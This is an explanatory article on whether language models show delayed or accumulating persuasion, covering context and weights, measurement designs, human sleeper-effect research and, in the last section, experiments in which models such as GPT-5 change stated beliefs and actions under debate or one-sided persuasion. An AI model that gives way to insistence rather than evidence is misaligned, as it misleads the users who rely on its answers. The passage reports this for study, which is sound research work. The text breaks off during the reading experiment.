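# Delayed and accumulating persuasion of language models in long contexts

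## What counts as delayed or accumulating persuasion in a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and hold conversations. A user's argument sometimes changes a chat model's answer. Here, persuasion means only that text arguing for an answer makes the model more likely to give it.

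A language model may reject a claim when a user first makes it and accept the same claim twenty turns later. The influence may have built up over those turns, or nothing may have built up and a model that occasionally gives way happened to do so at the twentieth request. Both cases can produce identical transcripts, so telling them apart requires measurement and careful wording.

Psychologists study a related pattern in people called the sleeper effect. Someone receives a persuasive message with a discounting cue, which is a reason to distrust it, such as a warning label or an unreliable source. The cue makes the message less persuasive at first. According to *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which discusses the effect in connection with fake-news warnings, people later stop linking the cue to the message in memory, and the message becomes more persuasive without being repeated. Psychologists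 still disagree about how often this happens.

### Context, weights and time

Whether a chat model could show anything similar depends on what carries over from one reply to the next, which in ordinary use is only text. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the software around the model resends the earlier turns with each new message. A developer can send just an identifier for the previous response, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. Anthropic also tells developers to send the full history each time, though a trial feature can hold it on the server for a few minutes. Caches may avoid repeating some of the computation without changing what the reply depends on.

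A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes its next reply, including earlier turns and documents. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window, which holds this text, to "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training.

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns context into a reply, and praise or arguments in a later conversation do not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Assistants that remember a user's name from last month do so by storing notes and placing them back in the context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, in which a man who cannot form new memories tattoos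 clues on himself.

One exception in research is the method in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which updates a subset of the weights while the model is in use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as a function of its context and its weights, so experience can affect behaviour through either. When the weights are fixed, any change during a conversation has to come through the context.

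For a language model, a delay consists of added text rather than elapsed time. If a user sends a message and returns two weeks later, the model receives the same text it would have received after two minutes, and the probabilities of its possible replies are the same. The exceptions are when the software inserts the date or the company has replaced the model in the meantime.

In studies of people, experimenters create a delay by filling time. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, before the test, participants spent 45 minutes on filler tasks such as checking simple sums and reading paragraphs of *The Great Gatsby*. For a language model, the equivalent is a series of neutral turns, meaning exchanges unrelated to the claim.

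The analogy is weak in one respect, because people forget during a delay, whereas the message and the warning both remain word for word in the model's context. So if the message gained influence after neutral turns, the most likely cause would be a change in how much each piece of earlier text affects the reply.

Some software does remove text, however. The version of Anthropic's guide written for its Claude 4.6 models describes chat interfaces that drop the oldest turns first, and "compaction", which replaces early parts of a long conversation with a summary. It also describes removing a model's earlier reasoning from later turns while keeping the conclusion. A summary that kept a claim but dropped the warning about it would resemble human forgetting fairly closely. Experimenters need to know whether any of these features are switched on.

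### Stated belief, and why "belief" means only that

In-context learning is a model's adjustment to examples and information in its context, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given three words of an invented language and their translations can use those words in a new sentence. Persuasion within a conversation is mechanically a case of in-context learning, because new text changes the probabilities of later text.

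A model's stated belief is the answer it gives when asked about a claim. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift in this belief as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the answer, x the question, ∅ an empty context and c the accumulated context. The paper adds that a model's stated belief may differ from any belief it holds internally, much as people give survey answers that sound acceptable.

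That caution is worth keeping because researchers disagree about whether "belief" fits a language model at all. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they call the evidence inconclusive and argue that the usual tests may not track such states even if they exist. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a more behavioural approach. They give a model sixteen different prompts about each case, infer a single hidden number from some of the replies, and test whether that number predicts the others.

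Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief would belong to the underlying model or to a single conversation. This is a practical difficulty for delayed persuasion because, after a long argument, a model may answer "yes" in one context window while the same model answers "no" in another. A stated belief avoids this problem because it is tied to a question asked in a particular context. The term covers both a model that says "yes" to end a quarrel and one in which something deeper has changed, without distinguishing between them.

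Before a model writes "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each. Researchers with access to these probabilities can read them directly, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) do in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Researchers without access can estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers. In *AMEL*, an experiment on models that judge many items within one conversation, Temkit (2026) runs each condition ten times and takes the share of each answer. Ten runs give only a coarse estimate, because they will usually produce no "yes" whether its probability is 0.01 or 0.03.

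Researchers often work with the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an answer. It makes small probabilities visible. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 is only nine percentage points, but it is tenfold, and the natural logarithm moves from about −4.6 to −2.3. A close relative is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0.50. Bigelow and colleagues model context as evidence that adds up on this scale:

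log-odds after the context = log-odds before it + weight of the evidence in the context

If that is roughly right, the same amount of evidence changes the probability much more when it is near one half than when it is near zero, where it barely moves.

### Six patterns in one invented example

Suppose a user wants a model to agree that copper bracelets relieve arthritis. The model first answers "no", and the user wants it to answer "yes", which is the target answer. A push is one turn in which the user argues for the target answer or insists on it, and adoption is the first reply in which the model accepts it. Each row below is a separate imaginary conversation, and the figures give the probability that the model would answer "yes" if asked at that point.

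| Pattern | What the turns contain | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift | A push at every turn | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hidden accumulation, then adoption | A push at every turn | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Repeated chances | A push at every turn | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Persistence | A push at turn 1, then neutral turns | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
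| Sleeper effect | A message with a warning at turn 1, then neutral turns | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Control for the sleeper effect | Neutral turns only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An experimenter can take these measurements without disturbing the conversation. Because the context is text, they can copy it, ask the question in the copy, and then discard the copy. A human subject can't be copied, so each answer they give becomes part of what they remember the next time they are asked.

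In an immediate shift, the first push produces the whole change and the later ones add nothing. In accumulation, each added piece of context makes the target answer more probable than the earlier pieces alone did. Users can't see this happening while the model's answer stays the same. In the second row, every push adds a similar amount, a little over one unit of log-odds, but only the fourth raises the probability of "yes" above 0.50. If the model always gives its more probable answer, the user reads "no" after each of the first three pushes and "yes" after the fourth, and will naturally credit the fourth argument with a change that all four produced.

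Many chat systems sample their answers from the model's probabilities, so a "yes" with a probability of 0.30 turns up about three times in ten, even though it is the less probable answer. A reader of a single transcript therefore can't see hidden accumulation, but someone who runs the same conversation a hundred times is much more likely to detect it.

Random sampling also produces late adoption without any accumulation. The hazard is the chance that a model gives in at a given push, among conversations in which it has not yet done so. In the row for repeated chances, the hazard is 0.05 at every push, so the tenth push is no stronger than the first. Yet after ten pushes, the model will have said "yes" at least once in about two out of five conversations.

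Persistence is influence that remains after the pushes have stopped or the user has withdrawn them. Both sudden and slow shifts can last, so persistence doesn't show how the influence arose. The influence also doesn't have to grow. In the table, the probability falls slightly and then stays steady.

In a sleeper effect, a message's influence grows without any new argument. For example, the probability is 0.05 after the message and its warning, and rises to 0.25 after three neutral turns, while the control doesn't change. The model would still usually answer "no", so the change might not appear in a transcript. If a message without a warning became more persuasive over neutral turns, that would also be delayed growth, but it would not be a sleeper effect, because there was no discounting cue to weaken the message's effect at first.

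### The comparisons that tell them apart

A single rising curve fits several of these patterns, so an experiment needs a second conversation for comparison. This is unusually easy to set up with chat models. Anthropic's interface accepts "synthetic" assistant turns, which are replies the model never wrote, so an experimenter can script two histories that differ in only one message.

**A control without the message** keeps the other turns and leaves out the persuasive content. It is necessary for showing a sleeper effect. If the control in the table had also climbed to 0.25, the rise would be due to the neutral turns. Showing persistence also requires this control, measured at the same late turn. Another control includes the message but no warning, to check that the warning initially suppressed the message's effect. If it didn't, the message may have been weak at first. *Beyond Sycophancy*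 (2026) uses a stricter control for single arguments, a prompt that restates the model's earlier answer and gives no argument against it, to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of returning to the subject.

**A control of equal length** helps separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies users who revise their instructions partway through a task. Its control conversations have the same number of turns as the others and user messages of similar length (13,200 characters on average, against 14,600), but the user states the final requirements at the start and afterwards only confirms that nothing has changed. Temkit compares histories in which 90% of the earlier verdicts go one way with evenly split histories, at 5, 10, 20 and 50 turns. If persuasion accumulates, the gap between the two should widen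 as turns are added. An evenly split history is not quite neutral because it contains judgments on both sides, so whether to use one or a neutral history depends on what the experimenter wants to rule out.

**A single early exposure** consists of one push at the beginning followed by neutral turns. The comparison is a conversation of the same length with a push at every turn. If both end at the same value, say 0.60, the later pushes had no additional effect, and the first push caused an immediate shift that persisted. If the conversation with repeated pushes ends higher, accumulation is the obvious explanation, but its last push is also closer to the question, which could account for the difference. Moving the single push to a later turn tests this possibility. Temkit similarly varies the position of five one-sided turns in a fifty-turn history, placing them together at the start or end or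 scattering them throughout.

**A fresh context** is a new conversation containing none of the earlier turns. The model's answer there gives the starting value, and repeating the question in many fresh contexts shows how much answers vary on their own. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model the same question once in a fresh context, once at the start of a conversation with four neutral follow-ups, and once in each of five separate fresh contexts. It treats variation across those five contexts as noise and counts only the variation within the conversation that exceeds it as drift.

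A model may say "yes" after several pushes only because it had several chances to, and testing for this requires one push in each fresh context. If four pushes in four separate conversations get a "yes" as often as four pushes in a row, a constant hazard (the same chance of success at each push) explains the result without any build-up. The question must keep the same form throughout. Partly for this reason, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which challenges a model repeatedly while keeping the whole history, restricts every answer to a fixed list of options.

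Persuasion also does not last beyond the conversation if the model's weights are fixed and no notes are stored. In a new conversation, the probability of "yes" returns to its original value, however far the earlier conversation moved it.

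## How good is the evidence for the sleeper effect in people?

Psychologists have looked for the sleeper effect since the Second World War, and two of them once asked in print whether they should give up. The evidence now supports a small effect that appears under narrow conditions. A surprising amount of that evidence comes from studies that used the same message, an argument against the four-day working week.

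### Army films and a Yale history class

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers propaganda films called *Why We Fight*. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield questioned soldiers either five days or nine weeks after a film and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. On some opinions, the difference between viewers and non-viewers was larger at nine weeks than at five days. In 1949 they named this the sleeper effect. They offered four explanations, and the most influential was that viewers at first discounted the film because of its source, then forgot the source sooner than the content.

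This early evidence was weak. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) pointed out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that the finding rested on only some of the questions, and that the 1949 report gave no rule for deciding in advance which opinions should show the effect. With enough questions, scores on some will rise by chance.

The film study also had only one source, so it couldn't compare a trusted source with a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, made that comparison with students in a Yale history class. Each student read four articles, each followed by the name of an author or publication. The name varied while the text stayed the same. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*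 in others. About 94% of the students rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

The source names had an immediate effect. A net 23.0% of cases moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted. Yet the students learned the facts about equally well from both, with 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers out of four on average. They had learned the distrusted material without accepting it, which is the necessary starting point for a sleeper effect.

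Four weeks later, 61 students were still available for the before-and-after comparison. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, later calculated how far opinions about the distrusted articles had moved, using an effect size called d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The rises on the four topics were 0.13, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.32, but the 95% confidence interval for each, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, included zero.

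### A rise in persuasion and a closing gap

Suppose a trusted source raises agreement with a claim by 20 points and a distrusted source raises it by 5. A month later, both groups are 5 points above where they started. The gap between the groups has closed, but neither group agrees more than it did right after the message. Psychologists call this a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received a discounting cue (a reason to doubt the message, such as a distrusted source) agree with the message more over time, and their agreement rises by more than that of people who never saw the message.

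The relative effect is weaker evidence because ordinary forgetting can produce it. Persuasion usually fades, and a message from a trusted source starts out more persuasive, so its effect can fall further. Only the absolute effect requires the discounted message to become more persuasive over time, which is unusual.

Even a genuine rise in agreement may only be recovery from a boomerang effect, in which a message initially pushes people away from its claim. As their irritation wears off, agreement climbs back towards its original level. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison group that receives no message.

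Many early reports looked much weaker by this standard. Thomas Cook reviewed 13 experiments in an unpublished 1971 paper and found little evidence of an absolute effect. In *The Sleeper Effect*, Capon and Hulbert (1973) concluded that the effect appeared only in restrictive designs that divided people by personality. According to Gillig and Greenwald, no study after 1949 had reported a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source, yet about three quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves presented the effect as established.

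Gillig and Greenwald wanted to use the sleeper effect to study how people reject persuasion, but they could not produce it. In seven experiments with 656 people, participants watched a videotaped message against routine medical check-ups or the widespread use of penicillin, or in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. In some experiments the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. In others the experimenters simply told participants that the content was not necessarily factual.

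After about two weeks, agreement with the discounted messages was essentially unchanged. Together, the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell when participants had no counterarguments ready, so the usual narrowing of the gap between trusted and discounted messages appeared without a true sleeper effect. Agreement with the vitamin C message did rise over time, but the message had first backfired, and people who had seen it still agreed less than people who had not.

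### Putting the discounting cue last

Gruder and colleagues (1978), in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect*, argued that a fair test must meet four conditions. The message must be persuasive on its own. The cue must cancel that persuasion completely. People must later separate the message from the cue, and this must happen while the message is still somewhat persuasive. If the cue cancels only part of the message's effect, less of it can emerge later.

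Their participants read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its important arguments. They then read a note stating that the article's conclusion was false. Some versions also contained phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which were meant to provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when someone tries to force a conclusion on them. Participants rated the source's trustworthiness before giving their opinion, and gave their opinion again weeks later.

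Kumkale and Albarracín list seven sets of results from these experiments. The table orders them by how much the message persuaded people at first, despite the cue, compared with people who had read no message.

| Message and discounting cue | Persuasion at first (d) | Later change (d, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day week: note restating and denying the conclusion, plus reactance | −0.02 | 0.39 (0.10 to 0.67) |
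| Four-day week: note, first experiment | −0.01 | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.75) |
| Four-day week: note denying the conclusion without restating it, plus reactance | 0.07 | 0.44 (0.07 to 0.82) |
| Four-day week: note restating and denying the conclusion | 0.15 | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Turning at a red light: note, first experiment | 0.33 | 0.00 (−0.36 to 0.36) |
| Four-day week: reactance only | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.10 to 0.44) |
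| Four-day week: note denying the conclusion without restating it | 0.40 | 0.05 (−0.22 to 0.33) |

The three clear rises all occurred where the cue had almost completely cancelled the message's initial effect. This fits the four conditions well, but part of the pattern comes from how the two columns are calculated. Both use the first measurement, because the later change is the second measurement minus the first. A group that happens to score low at first will therefore tend to show both little initial persuasion and a large later rise.

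*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) then reported 17 experiments that tested which parts of the procedure mattered. In 16 of them, a total of 478 people sat at a computer and read many short messages about invented brands or public policy. The delay between a message and the question about it consisted of up to 20 other tasks on the screen.

The first four experiments named the source above the message. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources closed in all four, but the discounted messages never gained influence. Moving the source to a later screen produced a significant rise in their influence in the seventh experiment, but the twelfth, a close replication, did not reproduce it. The tenth experiment found a rise when the source came before the message, but the next experiment did not.

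Across the 16 computer experiments, five of 26 tests were significant, four of them with the cue after the message. That is more than chance would usually produce, since about one false positive is expected from 26 tests. But the average effect was tiny: 0.065 when the cue came afterwards and −0.016 when it came before or with the message. (These values of d describe the slope over several delays, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.)

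The later computer experiments used more of the 1978 procedure. Participants wrote down each message's best argument, then saw the source and rated its trustworthiness. In one experiment, agreement rose over time, but the result was borderline. The researchers then used stronger messages, which were too persuasive for the cue to offset. After they strengthened the cue as well, agreement rose at short delays and fell again at longer ones. In two of these experiments, participants at first discounted even messages from trusted sources. Pratkanis and colleagues suspected that the rating task had made participants wary of every message.

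Their last experiment repeated the four-day-week study, with a telephone interview six weeks later. Of 400 students, 294 completed it. Agreement rose significantly when the note discrediting the article came after the full text, and fell slightly when the note came first. Only 8.4% of those who had read the article correctly recalled the note.

However, persuasion in this replication faded so much among people who read the article without a discounting note that, judged by the fourth of the 1978 conditions, apparently too little remained to produce a sleeper effect. Pratkanis and colleagues replied that their estimate was imprecise enough to allow for one. They also thought that the four-day-week article might be unusually well suited to producing the effect and that a broader set of topics might have given a weaker result.

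### Why a discounted message might recover

The original explanation was that people forget the source. But Hovland and Weiss found that most of their students could still name the sources after four weeks, so they proposed dissociation instead. In this account, a reader first stores the message together with the reason to distrust it. If asked for an opinion straight away, the reader recalls both and rejects the claim. The link between the two then weakens. When asked again later, the reader recalls the arguments without thinking of their source, but might still be able to name it if asked directly.

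If so, a reminder of the source should prevent the rise. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Kumkale and Albarracín report that agreement in that experiment changed by −0.21 with a reminder and by 0.11 without one. This pattern fits the prediction, although neither change was clearly different from zero.

Pratkanis and colleagues preferred an account they called differential decay, which treats the discounting cue as a second persuasive message that pushes the other way. Suppose the arguments move a reader's opinion by +10 and the cue moves it by −10, so there is no net change. Some weeks later, the arguments' effect has faded to +6 and the cue's to −2, so the reader's opinion stands at +4. On these assumptions, opinion rises because the cue's effect fades faster, but the rise is temporary because the arguments' effect keeps fading too. Opinion rose and fell in this way in the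 sixteenth experiment.

The original dissociation account predicts a rise in persuasion whether the cue comes before or after the message, as long as the link between them weakens, while differential decay predicts a rise mainly when the cue comes last. Differential decay draws on a 1959 experiment by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, who gave people two opposing messages in close succession. The later message had more influence at first, but the earlier one had more after a delay.

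A cue that comes first may also make people argue with the message as they read, so that their distrust becomes part of what they remember about it and can't fade separately. *The continued influence effect and situation models* uses similar reasoning to predict that source information that arrives late will affect judgments immediately but not after 45 minutes, whereas early information will shape how readers understand the events themselves.

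The experiments on cue position favour differential decay, but dissociation could also explain their results if a cue placed last forms a weaker link to the message, which then breaks more easily. Memory tests don't distinguish the two explanations either, because a person who fails to recall the cue may have lost the memory or may only need a better prompt.

### What the 2004 meta-analysis found

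Kumkale and Albarracín searched for published and unpublished studies up to March 2003. They kept those with a persuasive message, a discounting cue that worked as intended, and at least two later measurements of persuasion. This left 24 reports containing 72 separate data sets. Most participants were American university students. The delayed test came an average of 18 days after the message. The median group with a discounting cue had only 27 people.

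For each group, Kumkale and Albarracín subtracted the earlier average from the later one, divided by the pooled standard deviation and corrected for small samples. They gave more precise results more weight when averaging across groups. Where the same people answered twice, precision depended on the correlation between the two answers. Many studies did not report this, so they used an average correlation of 0.42 and found that values from 0 to 0.82 gave almost the same results.

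| Group | Data sets | Change over time (d, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Message with a cue to trust it | 47 | −0.21 (−0.27 to −0.15) |
| Message with a discounting cue | 72 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) |
| Message with no cue | 17 | −0.11 (−0.21 to −0.02) |
| No message | 13 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

These figures assume that all the studies estimate the same true effect. A second analysis, which allowed that effect to vary between studies, gave nearly the same averages.

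Discounted messages became slightly more persuasive, by 0.08, but people who saw no message moved by the same amount, so there was no absolute sleeper effect on average over all the studies. The gap between trusted and discounted messages narrowed by 0.29, and 0.21 of that came from trusted messages losing influence. People given discounting cues initially agreed with the message more than people who had seen no message (d = 0.19, interval 0.10 to 0.28), so a boomerang effect does not explain the results.

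Results vary widely between studies around the average. According to the elaboration-likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, arguments have a lasting effect when people are able and motivated to think about them. Its creators, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, predicted in 1986 that the sleeper effect would occur only in such people, and only when the cue came after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín tested this using three rough indicators of ability and motivation: whether people saw the message more than once, whether the topic affected them personally, and how much they already knew about it.

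| Condition | Cue before message (d, 95% interval) | Cue after message (d, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Message seen once | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.09) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| Message repeated | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.33) |
| Low personal relevance | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21) |
| High personal relevance | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Low or moderate knowledge | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) |
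| High knowledge | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) |

A clear rise appeared only when the cue came last and the indicator of thinking was high. This rise of about 0.25 was significantly larger than the change among people who saw no message, so it counts as an absolute sleeper effect.

However, the three indicators are not independent confirmations. Ten data sets combined a personally relevant topic with a cue after the message. Seven came from the 1978 experiments, two from the replication by Pratkanis and colleagues, and one from a later experiment by Kumkale's group. Eight of the ten used the four-day-week message or a shortened version of it. The same ten also supply nearly all the data for repeated messages followed by a cue. Kumkale and Albarracín's conclusions held when they excluded the 12 experiments taken from the 1988 paper, but that check still included the original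 four-day-week studies.

Smaller experiments on other topics had similar results, but their estimates are much less precise. David Mazursky and Yaacov Schul asked some readers of a car advertisement to imagine driving the car and to write down their thoughts about the arguments. Those readers became more persuaded over time (0.59, interval 0.01 to 1.16), while readers without the instructions did not (−0.26, interval −0.83 to 0.31). Joseph Priester and colleagues found a similar contrast between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't, but the intervals for both groups included zero.

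The initial impact of the message and the cue also mattered. Across 26 data sets, each additional 1.0 of initial persuasion went with 0.48 less growth later. This extends the pattern from the 1978 experiments but has the same arithmetic problem. Kumkale and Albarracín acknowledge this, calling the relationship "perhaps a statistical necessity". Initial impact also did not fully explain why the order of message and cue mattered.

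Persuasion later rose by 0.22 (interval 0.13 to 0.31) when the cue was a note declaring the message false, but by only 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) when it was a distrusted source. The notes always came after the message, which favours a larger rise. But when the distrusted source also came after the message, the rise was still 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21). The evidence is therefore weaker for the textbook version, in which people gradually accept a message from a source they distrust, than for the version in which a retraction loses its effect.

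Only 11 data sets reported how many people remembered the cue. In those, the sleeper effect was smaller when more people remembered the cue, as expected under both dissociation and differential decay. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign that journals had published mainly positive results, though they relied on two visual checks of how the effects were distributed. An earlier review by Mike Allen and James Stiff in 1989 says little about the conditions because, according to Kumkale and Albarracín, it did not meta-analyse them. In Kumkale and Albarracín's reanalysis of the 1988 experiments alone, the effect was 0.26 when the cue came last and participants had underlined the main points, and between 0.01 and 0.04 otherwise. These results agree closely with the full meta-analysis, but they again rely on the four-day-week article.

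### Weak arguments from trusted people

In all this work, the arguments were good, and the source or a note gave people a reason to doubt them. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, studied the reverse case, in which a trusted person gives weak arguments. The weak arguments then act as the discounting cue, so people who later remember the speaker better than the arguments should become more persuaded.

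In the first of three experiments, 215 students evaluated two advertisements for an invented campus group called the Gator Party. One advertisement listed the group's promises and the other described its candidates. Some students saw strong promises, such as financial support for students with good results, from candidates who lacked credibility. Others saw credible candidates with weak promises, such as cameras that would let students check the queue at the registrar's office from home.

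The students gave their opinion and then answered questions that directed their attention to either the promises or the candidates. After about 45 minutes of other tasks, they gave their opinion again. Because the questions came after the first opinion, they could affect only the second.

Across the three experiments, weak messages from credible sources gained influence over time when people had focused on the source, as did strong messages from distrusted sources when people had focused on the arguments. How well people recalled the arguments relative to the source statistically accounted for both patterns, which also appeared in the third experiment with a different topic and a two-week delay.

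This result weakens the assumption that sources are easier to forget than arguments. People seem to rebuild their opinion from whatever comes to mind when they are asked, and either the message or the speaker can have the stronger influence. The study also found the traditional sleeper effect on a topic other than the four-day week, though both researchers who wrote the meta-analysis were part of the group that ran it.

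### News, rumours and advertisements

People readily discount online material at first when its source seems less credible. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment by Heinbach and colleagues in which people read an invented article on superfoods under the name of a more or a less credible German news site. The more credible name produced more attitude change. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues that put the immediate advantage of credible sources at 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method.

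Results after a delay are less consistent. In *Source memory for advertisements* (2020), people rated product claims as less credible when a label identified them as advertising than when they appeared to come from a trusted testing organisation. The label's influence was much weaker at a later test. But average credibility had also fallen, so the smaller gap is evidence of a relative sleeper effect at most.

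Fact-checks seem to keep their effect better. In an experiment in *Combatting rumors around the French election* (2023), Americans read articles debunking false rumours about French politics. Over the next week, their belief in the rumours rose slightly, as a sleeper effect would predict, but stayed below its level before they read the fact-check. Practice at recalling the article improved people's memory of it without reducing their belief in the rumours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forgetting the correction causes the rise. However, the people who remembered the article best did believe the rumours less.

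*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warning labels on fake news "help briefly, but bias returns with time". Both dissociation and differential decay could explain why the benefit fades. The result would count as an absolute sleeper effect only if belief in the labelled stories rose above its earlier level, and rose by more than belief in comparable stories that people had not seen.

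### The conditions a comparison with models would need

A study that merely shows a model a dubious source and asks again later would repeat the design that failed for decades in people. The successful human experiments suggest a stricter set of requirements, which a later section turns into a test for language models:

- **A message that works.** People who see it without a discounting cue must be persuaded, and some of that persuasion must survive until the delayed test.
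- **A cue that cancels it.** Agreement should start close to the level of people who saw no message. If it starts well above that level, the cue was too weak, and if it starts below, a later rise may be a boomerang effect wearing off.
- **The cue after the message.** An explicit note that the conclusion is false has worked better than a disreputable source. The same cue placed first provides a useful comparison.
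- **Attention to the arguments.** Participants in the successful studies underlined the main points, chose the best argument or already cared about the topic.
- **A neutral delay.** It should contain no reminder of the cue, and it can last less than an hour if other material fills it.
- **A rise larger than the control's.** A closing gap between trusted and distrusted sources is not enough.

The experiment also needs several topics, because so much of the human evidence depends on one article. It needs far more observations than most of these studies had. If the correlation between the two measurements is 0.42, a group of about 150 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.25. A group of 27, the median in the meta-analysis, gives only about a 20% chance. Showing that the rise is larger than the change in a control group requires even more people.

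## How far do a model's answers move as arguments and reading accumulate?

Most experiments on language models have been simpler than the sleeper-effect studies. The experimenter records a model's answer, adds arguments or reading material to the context, and immediately asks again. *The Earth is Flat because...* (Rongwu Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early example, examined how models' stated beliefs respond to misinformation in a persuasive conversation.

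Geng and colleagues ran the broadest later experiment. A model answered a set of questions, then debated, listened to a persuader, read, or searched the web, and then answered the same questions again. Both times, they measured its stated belief by having it choose between a supporting and an opposing statement and separately rate its agreement from 0 to 100. They also measured its behaviour in scenarios, where it sometimes used software tools. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side each action favoured.

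A model's action can be weak evidence of its beliefs. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. It denied entry, and the judge recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls. But a model that favoured looser immigration laws might also have turned away someone without documents.

### Ten rounds of argument

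The debates used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raise safety concerns. One dilemma concerns street artists who have a permit to assemble in a public square but not to use loudspeakers. One request is for a guide to giving presents to public officials under an imaginary law that allows it. Geng and colleagues chose items on which two models from different companies disagreed, and ran each pair three times.

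In a debate, both models argued their side for ten rounds. In the persuasion condition, only one model tried to persuade the other, using one of five techniques: information, values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements by respected people. The table gives the percentage of items on which the model's answer or action changed sides.

| Model | Stated belief: debate | Stated belief: information | Behaviour: debate | Behaviour: information |
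|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

Only GPT-5 clearly changed its stated beliefs more often under one-sided persuasion than in debate. It changed between 60.8% and 72.7% of them, depending on the persuasion technique. DeepSeek V3.1 changed more often in debate than under any of the five techniques. The choice of technique did not significantly affect the behaviour of GPT-5 or Claude.

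These rates also depend on the opponent, so a different opponent might have produced a different ranking. GPT-5 and Claude appear to have argued with each other, and Geng and colleagues suggest that Claude's readiness to refuse risky requests helped it convince the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift may therefore be a move towards caution under pressure from a cautious opponent.

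Three runs on each of 60 dilemmas give 180 answers, but runs on the same dilemma are not independent. With a sample size of 60, the 95% margin of error on GPT-5's 54.7% is about ±13 percentage points. The difference between Claude's 24.9% and 27.2% is roughly four of the 180 answers. GPT-5's rise from 54.7% to 72.7% is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Reading fourteen political works

For the reading experiment, Geng and colleagues used 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and universal basic income. They chose fourteen books and other texts, seven conservative and seven progressive, by writers including Edmund Burke, Roger Scruton, Karl Marx and John Rawls. The model received up to 80,000 words of one work and was told to summarise the parts that best captured its spirit. In the research condition, an agent built on the model searched the web for material about the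 same work and wrote a report.

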